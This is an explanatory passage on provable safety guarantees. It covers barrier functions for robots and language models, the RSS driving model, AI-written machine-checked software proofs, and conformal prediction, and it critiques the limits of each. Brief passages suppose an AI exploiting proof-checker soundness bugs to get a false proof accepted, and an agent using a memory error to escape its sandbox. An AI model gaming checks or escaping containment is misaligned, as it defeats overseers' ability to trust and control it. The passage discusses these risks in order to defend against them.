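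Ames and colleagues acknowledge that noise and modelling errors can push a system out of its safe set, and point out that their condition then drives it back. That helps if a robot has drifted out of its lane, but it can't undo a car crash. The abstract of *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) states a weaker guarantee under disturbances, that the system stays within a relaxed version of the safe set. If the relaxed set allows margins down to −2 metres, the designer has to add at least 2 metres to every stopping distance, which works if somebody knows how large the disturbances can be.

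### Certificates proposed by neural networks

The braking example has an obvious barrier function, but a drone or a walking robot usually doesn't. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) notes that constructing Lyapunov functions automatically for general systems is still an open problem. Many researchers therefore train a neural network to propose one, often together with a second network that controls the system.

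Training penalises violations only at the states it samples, and the inequality might fail between them. A learned function becomes a certificate only after someone checks the inequality over the whole region. Verifiers do this much as robustness verifiers do for images, by computing bounds over pieces of the region and splitting any piece where the bounds are inconclusive. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) verified six learned barrier functions this way in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*. The easiest took 1,432 pieces and under two seconds, while the hardest took about three million pieces and 36 minutes.

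The check matters because learned barrier functions are often invalid. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested 24 neural barrier functions for systems of two to six dimensions. They proved 17 valid and the other seven invalid.

The work grows very quickly with the dimension of the state. Ten sample values per dimension give 100 combinations in two dimensions, a million in six and a trillion in twelve. The table shows how many dimensions two groups were able to handle.

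| Dimension | System | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Four simple systems, including a pendulum | Proof of convergence, in about 4 seconds each | Li and colleagues |
| 4 | A pole balanced on a moving cart | Proof of convergence, in 21 hours | Li and colleagues |
| 6 | A mathematical test system | Two barrier functions proved and two refuted, in 6 minutes to 9 hours each | Ren and colleagues |
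| 6 | A drone that moves in a vertical plane | Proof that it stays in a region, but not that it converges, in 58 hours | Li and colleagues |
| 12 | A drone that moves in all directions | No proof | Li and colleagues |

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) shows that the system reaches a small zone around the target, less than 0.1% of the certified region, and stays there. For the twelve-dimensional drone, Li and colleagues simulated more than a million flights from random starting states, and all converged. But a search could often still find states where the Lyapunov inequality failed.

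These two findings are compatible. A failed inequality shows that the proposed function is not a certificate, but the drone may still be stable. A million successes from random starts suggest, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about three in a million random starts fail. That may be good enough for many purposes, but it doesn't rule out a small region from which the drone always crashes.

Li and colleagues also found a mistake in two earlier methods for learning controllers with certificates. A Lyapunov proof requires the system to stay at the target once it gets there. A controller released with a 2024 method by Jiarui Wang and Mahyar Fazlyab did not meet this condition, although the theorem itself was correct. The controller should have applied no force to an object at rest on its target, but it applied a force of 0.37, which would move the object away.

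More recent work makes more realistic assumptions. Wei and colleagues allowed for disturbances up to a known limit and tested their method on six simulated systems, including a robot arm. Scale is still the main obstacle. According to *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), the best current tools cannot yet handle the networks and dynamics of real autonomous machines.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for self-driving cars

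Self-driving cars have too many sensors and possible surroundings to verify whole in this way. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed proving properties of the car's driving rules instead. All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology.

They wanted a proof because testing would take too long. They thought the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer than human drivers, who have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. Showing that by test driving would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to repeat the test driving after every change to the planning software.

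No proof can show that a car will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop one of them from swerving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore set the goal that a car should never *cause* a crash. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns five common-sense rules into mathematics, starting with "Do not hit someone from behind."

For that rule, they calculate the minimum distance that a car must keep from the car in front:

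d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time, during which it may still be accelerating at up to a. After that it brakes at b_r or harder, while the front car brakes at b_f at most. The formula adds the distance the rear car covers before and during braking, and subtracts the front car's stopping distance. For the braking example, with a stationary obstacle, no acceleration and a half-second delay, it gives 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

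While the distance is safe, the car may drive without restriction. Once the distance becomes unsafe, the car must start braking within the response time and keep braking until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. The minimum distance is chosen so that this response always prevents a collision. The proof then repeats this argument from the new safe position, so it covers drives of any length. If every driver followed the rules and kept to the assumptions, there would be no crashes.

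The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than the assumed limit b_f, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge. A very high b_f would make that unlikely, but with no limit at all, the following car would have to treat every moving car ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic would come to a halt. The researchers wanted regulators to choose the values.

The proof also assumes that the car correctly locates everything around it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle perception separately, with a probabilistic argument that relies on independent sensing systems. If their failures are unrelated, two systems that each fail about once in 30,000 hours would both fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Joint failures would be far more common if fog could disable both systems at once.

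RSS does poorly on the second of the five checks, whether the property matches the harm. It concerns who causes an accident, but passengers want to avoid injury whoever is to blame. The fifth rule helps, because it requires a car to avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another. But a fleet could follow RSS perfectly and still have many crashes if other people drive badly. The paper states this, so its claim that the car will cause no accidents "from a Planning perspective" is fair, except that it leaves out the assumptions about other drivers.

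*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines the RSS distance formula. The paper confirms that the formula works in common situations, but finds that it can miss collisions that happen before the two cars stop, because it compares only their stopping positions. Intel funded the project, employed Weast, and was using RSS in its test cars with Mobileye.

Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 metres per second and, after half a second at constant speed, brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The front car is travelling at 20 metres per second and brakes immediately at 4 metres per second squared. The formula requires a gap of 21.25 metres. If the gap is 22 metres, the rear car's calculated stopping point is 0.75 metres behind the front car. But three and a half seconds after the front car starts braking, the rear car's calculated position is 1.5 metres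 past the front car's rear bumper, so the cars would already have crashed. A safe gap would be 23.5 metres. The original proof assumes in passing that the rear car has the weaker brakes, but the stated result omits this condition. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for the missing cases.

They worry more that nobody knows the right numbers to put in. Braking depends on tyres, slope, bends, brake wear and the strip of road under each wheel. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared track while the car behind slides on ice half a metre to the side. They calculated safe distances for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, with a half-second response time. If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity) and the front car at up to 1 g, the safe distance is 40.5 metres. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 g, the distance is 695 metres.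 Across all the conditions they considered, it ranged from 1.4 to 727 metres.

A car that always assumed the worst road conditions would be too cautious to be useful in good weather. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already suggested different parameter values for wet roads, ice and snow. Koopman and colleagues develop this idea by dividing driving conditions into many narrow categories, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and proving safety within each. The car then has to recognise which category it is in, and Koopman and colleagues accept that it can do so only with some probability. This seems the right way to use such a proof, because it shows people exactly what they still have to measure.

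Other researchers have worked on the fourth check, whether the proved object is the one that runs. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-assisted proof that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel. Its method translates the verified model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, then uses simulations to measure how accurately the model describes motion. The proof doesn't cover sideways movement, such as changing lanes.

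### Barrier functions for text

Researchers have recently applied barrier functions to large language models. These models write one token at a time, so researchers can treat the text so far, or the numbers inside the model that represent it, as the state of a dynamical system. An early example is CBF-LLM by Miyaoka and Inoue, which *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) cites.

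A language model generates text one token at a time, so the inequality needs a version for discrete steps. *Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives one for control systems in general, which requires h after each step to be at least (1 − η) times its previous value, where η is between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1, and developers want the score to stay at or below 0.5. They set h = 0.5 minus the score and choose η = 0.2. If the text so far scores 0.2, then h is 0.3, and after the next token it must be at least 0.24. A filter therefore discards every candidate token that would raise the score above 0.26. If h starts at zero or above and keeps at least 80% of its value at each step, it can never become negative, so the score never exceeds 0.5.

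Other methods steer the model instead of discarding tokens. *BarrierSteer* (2026) uses a learned safety classifier to define a safe set of the model's internal states, and corrects the state whenever it would leave that set as the model writes. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes a theorem about models steered through one extra token placed before the text. The theorem shows that, under mild technical assumptions, a toxicity classifier is a valid control barrier function for almost every setting of the language model's weights.

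A language model is easier to model than a car in one respect. It is a program, so its developers can calculate its next state without having to estimate something like road friction. But the safety property is less reliable, because the "safe set" is whatever the classifier scores as safe, whereas a car's distance from a wall is a physical fact. If the classifier misses 5% of harmful replies, 50 out of 1,000 such replies lie inside the safe set, and the theorem holds for all of them. The survey's theorem, as stated, doesn't require the classifier to be accurate.

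Steering might even make the classifier's mistakes more common. Barrier methods typically look for the smallest correction that satisfies the inequality, and the smallest change that improves a classifier's score may be one that fools it, as in adversarial examples. Developers can't learn from the barrier theorem how often this happens. They would have to run experiments in which people, or a classifier that played no part in the steering, judge the finished replies, and count how many are harmful.

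The survey describes the guarantee fairly carefully, as keeping text within "specified safety constraints, such as toxicity thresholds". The phrase "LLM Safety via Learning Barrier Steering" in the full title of *BarrierSteer* overstates the result, because the theorem guarantees that a classifier's score stays within bounds, and safety also depends on whether the classifier is right.

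## Machine-checked proofs about software

Proofs about cars depend on estimates of quantities such as tyre grip. Software is easier to describe exactly, because a program's instructions and input determine what it does, as long as the hardware works. Researchers can therefore prove detailed statements about programs and check the proofs by computer.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking proofs. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are well-known examples. The user writes definitions, states a theorem and supplies a proof, all in a formal language. A small part of the proof assistant, called the kernel, then checks every step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. (The core of an operating system is also called a kernel, but the two have nothing to do with each other.)

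Suppose a programmer defines abs(x) as x when x is zero or more, and as −x otherwise. The specification is that abs(x) ≥ 0 for every whole number x. The proof has two cases. If x is zero or more, abs(x) is x, which is not negative. If x is negative, abs(x) is −x, which is positive. Once the kernel accepts both cases, the theorem is proved for all of the infinitely many whole numbers.

Who wrote a proof doesn't affect whether the kernel accepts it. Kleppmann points out that an AI can safely hallucinate when it writes proofs, because the kernel will reject any invalid proof and the AI will have to try again. A kernel would also have rejected Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour conjecture. Rocq accepted Georges Gonthier's proof of the conjecture in 2005. That proof was about 60,000 lines long, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

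The kernel cannot check whether the definitions mean what people think they mean. In the example, "whole number" has its mathematical meaning, with no largest or smallest value. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, which can hold only values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The absolute value of the lowest is one more than the highest. On most computers the result wraps around to −2,147,483,648, so the program returns a negative number even though the theorem is true.

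The specification is also weaker than it looks, because a function that returns 0 for every input satisfies it. To exclude that function, the programmer has to add the requirement that abs(x) equals x or −x. The kernel gives no warning if this requirement is missing.

A software proof's trusted computing base is everything the proof assumes to be correct. This includes the kernel, the specification, the hardware, and the formal description of how the programming language or processor behaves. If the proof is about source code, the base also includes the compiler, which translates that code into machine instructions.

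Users can also add axioms, which are statements that the kernel accepts without proof. The Ethereum Foundation lists four for its proofs about SP1, a virtual computer for blockchain applications. One assumes that an optional channel between a simulated processor and its host machine is off, which is harmless if the channel really is off. But if an axiom contradicts the rest of the system, anyone can use it to prove any statement.

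People can test whether a definition matches the world. Engineers use the language Sail to describe exactly what each instruction of a processor does. According to the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, they can read these descriptions as documentation, run them to predict what a chip should do, and automatically turn them into definitions for a proof assistant. If a chip and its description give different results in a test, one of them is wrong.

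### No crashes in 239 test programs

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem published the largest project of this kind so far. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

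All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. For each library, programmers have written small test programs that pass an input to some of the library's functions. A fuzzer runs these programs repeatedly to find inputs that cause a crash. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expectation behind these tests, that no input should cause a crash, into theorems.

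EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes theorems that each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without crashing, breaking an assertion (a condition programmers write into the code as a check) or committing a memory error. Memory errors, such as writing outside the space a program has reserved, matter most for security because attackers can often use them to take over a computer.

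A fuzzer could never test every possible input. Each byte of a file has 256 possible values, so the number of possible inputs has about 154 million digits.

The theorems are about compiled programs for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple set of instructions, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction.

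The work took a few weeks, far less time than verifying seL4, a small operating-system core. But the seL4 proof is much stronger. It shows that the software does what its specification requires, which implies that common programming errors are absent.

Trying to prove a false theorem about a program is also a good way to find bugs, because the proof fails where the program is wrong. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, that let attackers write outside reserved memory. The guarantee doesn't cover unpatched versions of such libraries.

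The conditions of the theorems leave several kinds of failure possible.

| Condition | Failure that remains possible |
|---|---|
| The program is one of the 239 tests | An application crashes in a library function that no test calls |
| The input is under 64 MB | A larger file causes a crash |
| The program has a single thread | Two threads change the same data at the same moment |
| All the code is in one fixed file | A program loads a faulty version of a library when it starts |
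| The processor and Linux behave as modelled | A memory chip flips a bit |
| Only crashes, memory errors and broken assertions count as failures | The program gives a wrong answer |

The processor model is a limitation today because most laptops and servers don't use RISC-V. A proof about a RISC-V program doesn't carry over to the same library compiled for an Intel chip, so it falls short on the fourth check, whether the proved object is the one that runs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what may be the first published proof of its kind for x86, the design that Intel chips use, which is much more common than RISC-V but harder to model.

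The last row of the table describes a more lasting limitation. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that break the unwritten rules of how software should work and rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. A login program that accepts every password but never crashes would satisfy the no-crash theorem, even though it lets attackers in.

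Proving that software is correct requires a specification of what it should do. In two smaller experiments that OpenNET describes, Claude wrote such a specification and proved that code met it. In the first, it proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. In the second, it wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matched a formal account of the language. The researchers then compared the interpreter with the usual version of Python on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, leaving roughly 850 disagreements, all of them known edge cases. The proof could not have revealed these because it covered only whether the interpreter matched the formal account, not whether it matched the usual version of Python.

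Anthropic accurately summarizes the main result by saying that Claude proved "security properties", but the introduction is less precise. It calls for ways to prove that code is "free of bugs" and suggests that formal verification could do this. A proof that a program has no bugs would guarantee much more than a proof that it doesn't crash.

Three weeks later Google DeepMind announced a proof with a more ambitious specification. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that AI agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. This property is much closer to what users care about, since a messaging app can leak every message without crashing. However, the proof covers only a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole code library, according to EconoTimes' *Google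 DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). The announcement's title overstates the result by omitting this limit.

### Faults outside the proofs

An April 2026 experiment tested how lean-zip, a verified compression program, held up under attack. Ten AI agents had written the program in Lean, along with proofs about it. One of its main theorems is that compressing less than a gigabyte of data and then decompressing it returns exactly the original data. This rules out corrupted files, but not problems with a malicious file that another program created.

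*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend in which a programmer had Claude look for bugs in lean-zip. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up when it learned that the code "had no bugs". Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks. In about 105.8 million test runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults outside that code.

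The first bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. An archive includes a figure for the size of its contents, and in a file of only 156 bytes that figure can be billions of gigabytes. Lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure, and crashed. The ordinary unzip program first compares the figure with the size of the file. Nobody had proved anything about this part of lean-zip, so lean-zip fails the fifth check (whether the proved part covers the whole system).

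The other fault was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, adding 24 wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes but copied data as if it had room for n. Every version of Lean up to then had this fault. The runtime is part of the trusted computing base, so no proof about lean-zip could have excluded the fault.

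The result is still encouraging, because compression programs written in C have suffered from memory errors for decades. But some of the credit belongs to the Lean language, which prevents most such errors even in programs without proofs. Separating the effect of the language from that of the proofs would require fuzzing an unverified Lean program in the same way. The blog post's title is also a little unfair, since the proofs covered certain properties of part of the program and both faults were elsewhere.

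Earlier studies found much the same pattern. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported finding more than 325 bugs in C compilers by compiling random programs. They used about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found errors only in its unverified code. John Regehr (2026), who worked on that study, called it a "very similar experience" to the lean-zip test.

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, programs that run on several computers and must keep their data consistent. They found 16 bugs, none in the protocols the developers had proved correct. Many were in the code that connected the verified part to the network and the disk. Others were in the specifications and in the tools that ran the proofs, which is more worrying because a mistake there can make a proof worthless without anyone noticing.

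### Faults inside the proofs

Cryptography suits proof assistants because its algorithms have exact mathematical definitions and a single wrong digit can break them. Yet in *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) found thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries whose developers advertise formal verification.

Nine were in unverified code. One concerned the order in which computers store the bytes of a number. The number 258 is 1 × 256 + 2, so some computers store it as the bytes 1 and 2, and others as 2 and 1. A program that reads them in the wrong order gets 2 × 256 + 1, or 513. In libcrux, this kind of mix-up caused real failures to decrypt messages in Signal. In another case, a counter could wrap around and make the library reuse a number that it must use only once.

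The other four were in specifications and proofs. Three concerned ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging keys meant to withstand quantum computers. One specification had a wrong constant, another left out a step of the calculation, and one proof had a false conclusion. The fourth was a wrong description of multiplication in ML-DSA, a related standard for digital signatures. Proofs about the fast version for Intel chips used that description as an axiom, so they were unsound.

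When a specification is wrong, a sound proof means that the program has the same error. If the program is nevertheless right, the proof depends on a false assumption or is not about that program. In both cases, users don't have the assurance that the word "verified" suggests, which is why Kobeissi's four cases matter more than the other nine.

A week after Kobeissi first submitted the paper, Cryspen, the company that develops libcrux, gave its own account in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), which covers the same subject but doesn't mention the paper. Bhargavan wrote that libcrux was a young, pre-release library whose documentation listed which parts had proofs and which properties the proofs covered. Bhargavan also wrote that several bugs had turned up recently, including one Bhargavan had introduced, but "so far" none in verified code. Kobeissi kept revising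 the paper until late June, and the final version includes the four faults in specifications and proofs.

Bhargavan's stronger evidence comes from HACL*, an older library used in Firefox and Linux. Its developers generated 135,000 lines of code from verified sources and added 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years they twice found mistakes in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the connecting code, although it is only about 1% of the total. If that record is accurate, verification greatly reduced the amount of code that people had to worry about.

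The two sides agree on more than the phrase "verification theatre" suggests. Bhargavan accepts that a proof about source code is not an unconditional proof about the program that runs, and that week Cryspen began rewriting its documentation to describe its guarantees more precisely. Kobeissi also examined Amazon's verified cryptographic code and found the same types of failure. The Cryspen and Amazon projects differed in how clearly they described what they had proved and in how they rechecked proofs when the code changed. Both practices would take fairly little effort to improve.

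### When an AI writes the proofs

For decades, anyone who spent years on a proof had good reason to choose a theorem worth proving, and other experts examined the result. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that these informal safeguards are disappearing. His rough guess is that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified" software by a thousand, and nobody can review that many specifications. He wants people to stop using the phrase and instead state which properties have been proved.

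Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* proves a property of one piece of Binder, the part of Linux that Android apps use to exchange messages. Given one axiom about the sizes of data types, the code that decodes the bytes a program sends returns either a valid object or an error code and never panics, whatever those bytes are. The claim is clearly limited to this piece of code and one kind of failure.

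An AI that writes both the formal description of a program and the proof can make the same mistake in each. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude translate a software toolkit into Lean and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome the result but say it doesn't settle whether the code is correct, because the proofs are about the translation. They have an interest in saying this, since their company sells help with specifications, but the argument is sound.

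People can make this mistake without AI. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that every transaction a blockchain accepts can pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks in 2025 and was about a model of the code. Until the developers later connected it to the code, a programming error could have let the blockchain accept a transaction that couldn't pay its fees, without invalidating the proof.

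Even the kernel can have bugs. In 2026 Lean's developers fixed soundness bugs in it, which could have let it accept a proof of a false statement. A mathematician is unlikely to hit such a bug by accident, but an AI under pressure to get a proof accepted might search for one. Keles reports that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this in mind. One precaution is to check the proof with a second, independently written kernel as well, so that a false proof has to get past both.

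Kleppmann is right that nobody has to trust the author of a proof, but somebody has to read the theorem, the definitions and the list of axioms, and that person should not be the AI that wrote them. This takes a minute for the absolute value function, but experts may disagree about what the specification of a messaging app should be.

### What software proofs offer AI safety

AI companies run their models on ordinary software, which has bugs. An attacker could use a memory error to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. An AI agent could use one to escape a sandbox, a closed environment in which developers test it. Proofs could rule out many of these bugs. In June 2026 the research organisation RAND published a survey of formal-methods experts on this subject. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), it examined whether formal methods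 could "meaningfully secure" the infrastructure on which AI runs.

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, held a workshop on similar questions that August. Its *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) contrasts AI agents, whose behaviour varies from run to run, with formal methods, which might provide "guaranteed boundaries" around them. Proving a theorem about a boundary doesn't require understanding the agent. For example, a proof that a sandbox allows writing to only one folder can cover every sequence of requests that any program could make.

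The other benefit is safer AI-written code. People struggle to review everything that AI writes, and Kleppmann would rather have AI-generated code with a proof than handwritten code without one. A presentation by Lean (2026) describes a Google team building tools that let developers or AI agents write specifications next to their code in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. The team is concentrating on the sections where programmers switch off Rust's protections, which account for about two thirds of vulnerabilities in Rust software.

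These proofs don't certify a model's intentions or judgement. Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to a payment program and proves that the program always sends the exact amount requested to the account requested. A fraudster emails a false invoice for £40,000, and the agent requests payment. The program sends the money as requested, so the theorem still holds. Verifying the software that runs the model wouldn't have helped either, because it would only guarantee that the computer correctly calculated the model's bad decision.

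Verifiers for small neural networks can't close this gap, because they also need a specification, and nobody has a formal definition of a good decision about an invoice. Some researchers hope to specify and prove an AI's effects on the world, a much harder problem. Keles expects software to become harder to specify the closer it gets to its users, much as a comfortable car seat is harder to specify than an engine.

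The company can still prove, for example, that the payment program never sends more than £1,000 a day without a person's approval. The agent may be just as easy to fool as before, but if the approval step works and the person is careful, the fraudster gets at most £1,000 a day.

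## Conformal prediction: error rates averaged over cases

Conformal prediction uses a collection of checked answers to provide a guarantee about new ones. It can be used where people can check individual answers but nobody can write a formal specification of a correct one, as with diagnoses or biographies. The program gives a set of candidate answers instead of a single one, and the theorem guarantees the set's coverage, the probability that it contains the correct answer. Developers don't need to understand how the model works, so the method suits large language models, which are still too big for most other kinds of proof. But the guaranteed error rate is an average over many cases, and the rate for any particular case may be much higher.

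### Ninety-nine questions and a threshold

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains split conformal prediction, the most widely used version. Suppose a language model answers multiple-choice questions by giving each of four options a probability. Its developer wants sets of options that contain the right one 90% of the time, and has 99 calibration cases, which are questions with known answers that the model did not see in training.

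1. For each calibration question, compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option. A high score means the model did badly.
2. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.80.
3. For a new question, keep every option that would score 0.80 or less, which means every option with a probability of at least 0.20.

If the model gives one option a probability of 0.93, the prediction set contains only that option. If the probabilities are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, it contains the first two. With n calibration cases and a permitted error rate α, the developer takes the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

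The proof needs only one assumption, exchangeability, which means that anyone could shuffle the calibration questions and the new question without changing their joint distribution. Independent random draws from the same pool satisfy it. Suppose somebody later looks up the right answer to the new question and computes its score. Among all 100 scores, it is equally likely to be in any position. The set misses the right answer only if the new score is higher than at least 90 of the calibration scores, which puts it in one of the positions from 91 to 100. The chance of that is 10 in 100. (Ties can only make a miss less likely.)

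This argument doesn't require a good model. If the model's probabilities were unrelated to the right answers, every wrong option would be as likely to stay in the set as the right one, so the sets would contain 3.6 of the four options on average. The guarantee would still hold, but it would be nearly vacuous because the sets would exclude almost nothing. Users could at least see this problem, because the sets would be large.

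Small calibration sets also lead to vacuous guarantees. With eight cases and a 90% target, the formula sets the threshold at the ninth score, but there are only eight, so the program has to keep every option. A 99% target requires at least 99 cases, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the worst score among them.

### What the 90% averages over

The theorem's 90% is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, but a developer usually calibrates once and keeps the threshold. If the 99 questions happened to be easy, the threshold will be too strict and the sets will miss too many right answers. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of coverage across calibration sets. With 99 cases and a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage is about 3 percentage points, so roughly one developer in six ends up with coverage below 87%. With 1,000 cases, which Angelopoulos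 and Bates consider sufficient for most purposes, it is about 1 point.

The 90% is also an average over questions, which researchers call a marginal guarantee. Suppose four fifths of the questions are easy, and the sets contain the right answer for 97.5% of those but only 60% of the rest. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%, which meets the guarantee. More data won't fix the low coverage on the harder questions, because the theorem guarantees only the average.

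A guarantee of 90% for each individual case would be much better, but it is impossible without further assumptions. Vladimir Vovk proved this, as did Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) states the result for inputs that vary continuously, such as a patient's blood pressure and weight. With such inputs, a developer never has a calibration case exactly like the new one, so the data can't rule out any diagnosis for patients with precisely these measurements. To guarantee 90% coverage for them whatever the true distribution of diagnoses, a method has to list practically every diagnosis. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) looks for weaker guarantees that would still be useful to individuals, and finds that even some of these are very hard to achieve.

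Developers can get a guarantee for each of several groups by calibrating each group separately. This takes many more checked cases. For example, eight groups with 99 cases each need 792. Each guarantee is still an average over its group, which can contain both easy and hard cases.

### Limiting an average loss

Some answers are partly right. For example, a program that outlines a tumour in a scan may miss 5% of the tumour's pixels or all of them. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends conformal prediction to any loss that has an upper limit and never rises as the program becomes more cautious. In the tumour example, the loss is the share of tumour pixels missed, and the program becomes more cautious by marking more pixels as possible tumour.

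Suppose a hospital wants an expected loss of at most 10% and has 99 calibration scans. It picks the least cautious setting at which the losses on those scans total no more than 9. Even if the program missed the whole tumour in the next scan, a loss of 1, the total for all 100 scans would be at most 10, or 10% on average. Exchangeability then makes the expected loss on the new scan at most 10%.

The guarantee limits only an average, so the program could still miss the whole tumour in one patient in ten. Some researchers impose a similar limit on average cost during training.

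The condition that caution never raises the loss is also essential. *Conformal Risk Control* constructs a case with many settings that nearly all have the same true error rate. With enough settings, one will do well on the calibration data by luck, and the method will pick that setting even though it is no better than the others on new cases.

Wang, Fan and Wang (2025), in *SAFER*, apply risk control to open-ended questions, which have no fixed list of options. Their program first calculates how many answers a language model must generate so that, for example, at most 5% of questions get no acceptable answer. If the model can't meet that limit within a set number of attempts, the program abstains. Otherwise it filters out the most uncertain answers, discarding all the acceptable ones at most 10% of the time. The combined error rate is at most 5% plus 10% of the remaining 95%, or 14.5%. On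 trivia questions, the actual rates for five models were between 12.5% and 13.8%.

The paper says the combined limit holds with high confidence, such as 95%, over the choice of calibration set. The limit in the first step does, but standard risk control bounds only the average risk over calibration sets, so the claim for the whole procedure looks too strong.

### Deleting claims until the rest are true

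A biography written by a language model may contain twenty claims, some of them false. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed deleting the doubtful ones. Their program has GPT-4 write an answer, splits it into separate claims and gives each claim a confidence score. The most successful scoring method was to have GPT-4 write five more answers and count how many contained the claim. The program deletes every claim that scores below a threshold and combines the rest into a new answer.

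To calibrate the threshold, people mark each claim in the calibration answers as acceptable or not. Each answer's threshold is the lowest one that removes all its unacceptable claims. If the unacceptable claim that recurs most often appears in three of the five extra answers, that answer's threshold has to be above three. With 99 answers and a 90% target, the program uses the 90th lowest of these thresholds. A new answer then has at most a 10% chance of needing a stricter threshold, by the same argument about positions as before.

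At least 90% of the shortened answers, on average, will therefore contain no false claims. The theorem doesn't limit how bad the remaining answers are, so every claim in them could be false. It also doesn't require the shortened answers to be useful. An empty answer counts as correct because it contains no false claims, so a program that deleted everything would satisfy a 100% guarantee. The proof relies on counting empty answers as correct, because there has to be some threshold that makes any answer safe.

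How much text remains must therefore be measured. Mohri and Hashimoto tested their method on 50 prompts from each of three collections and checked the claims by hand. For biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from under a third to about 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, removing a tenth of the claims produced a similar gain.

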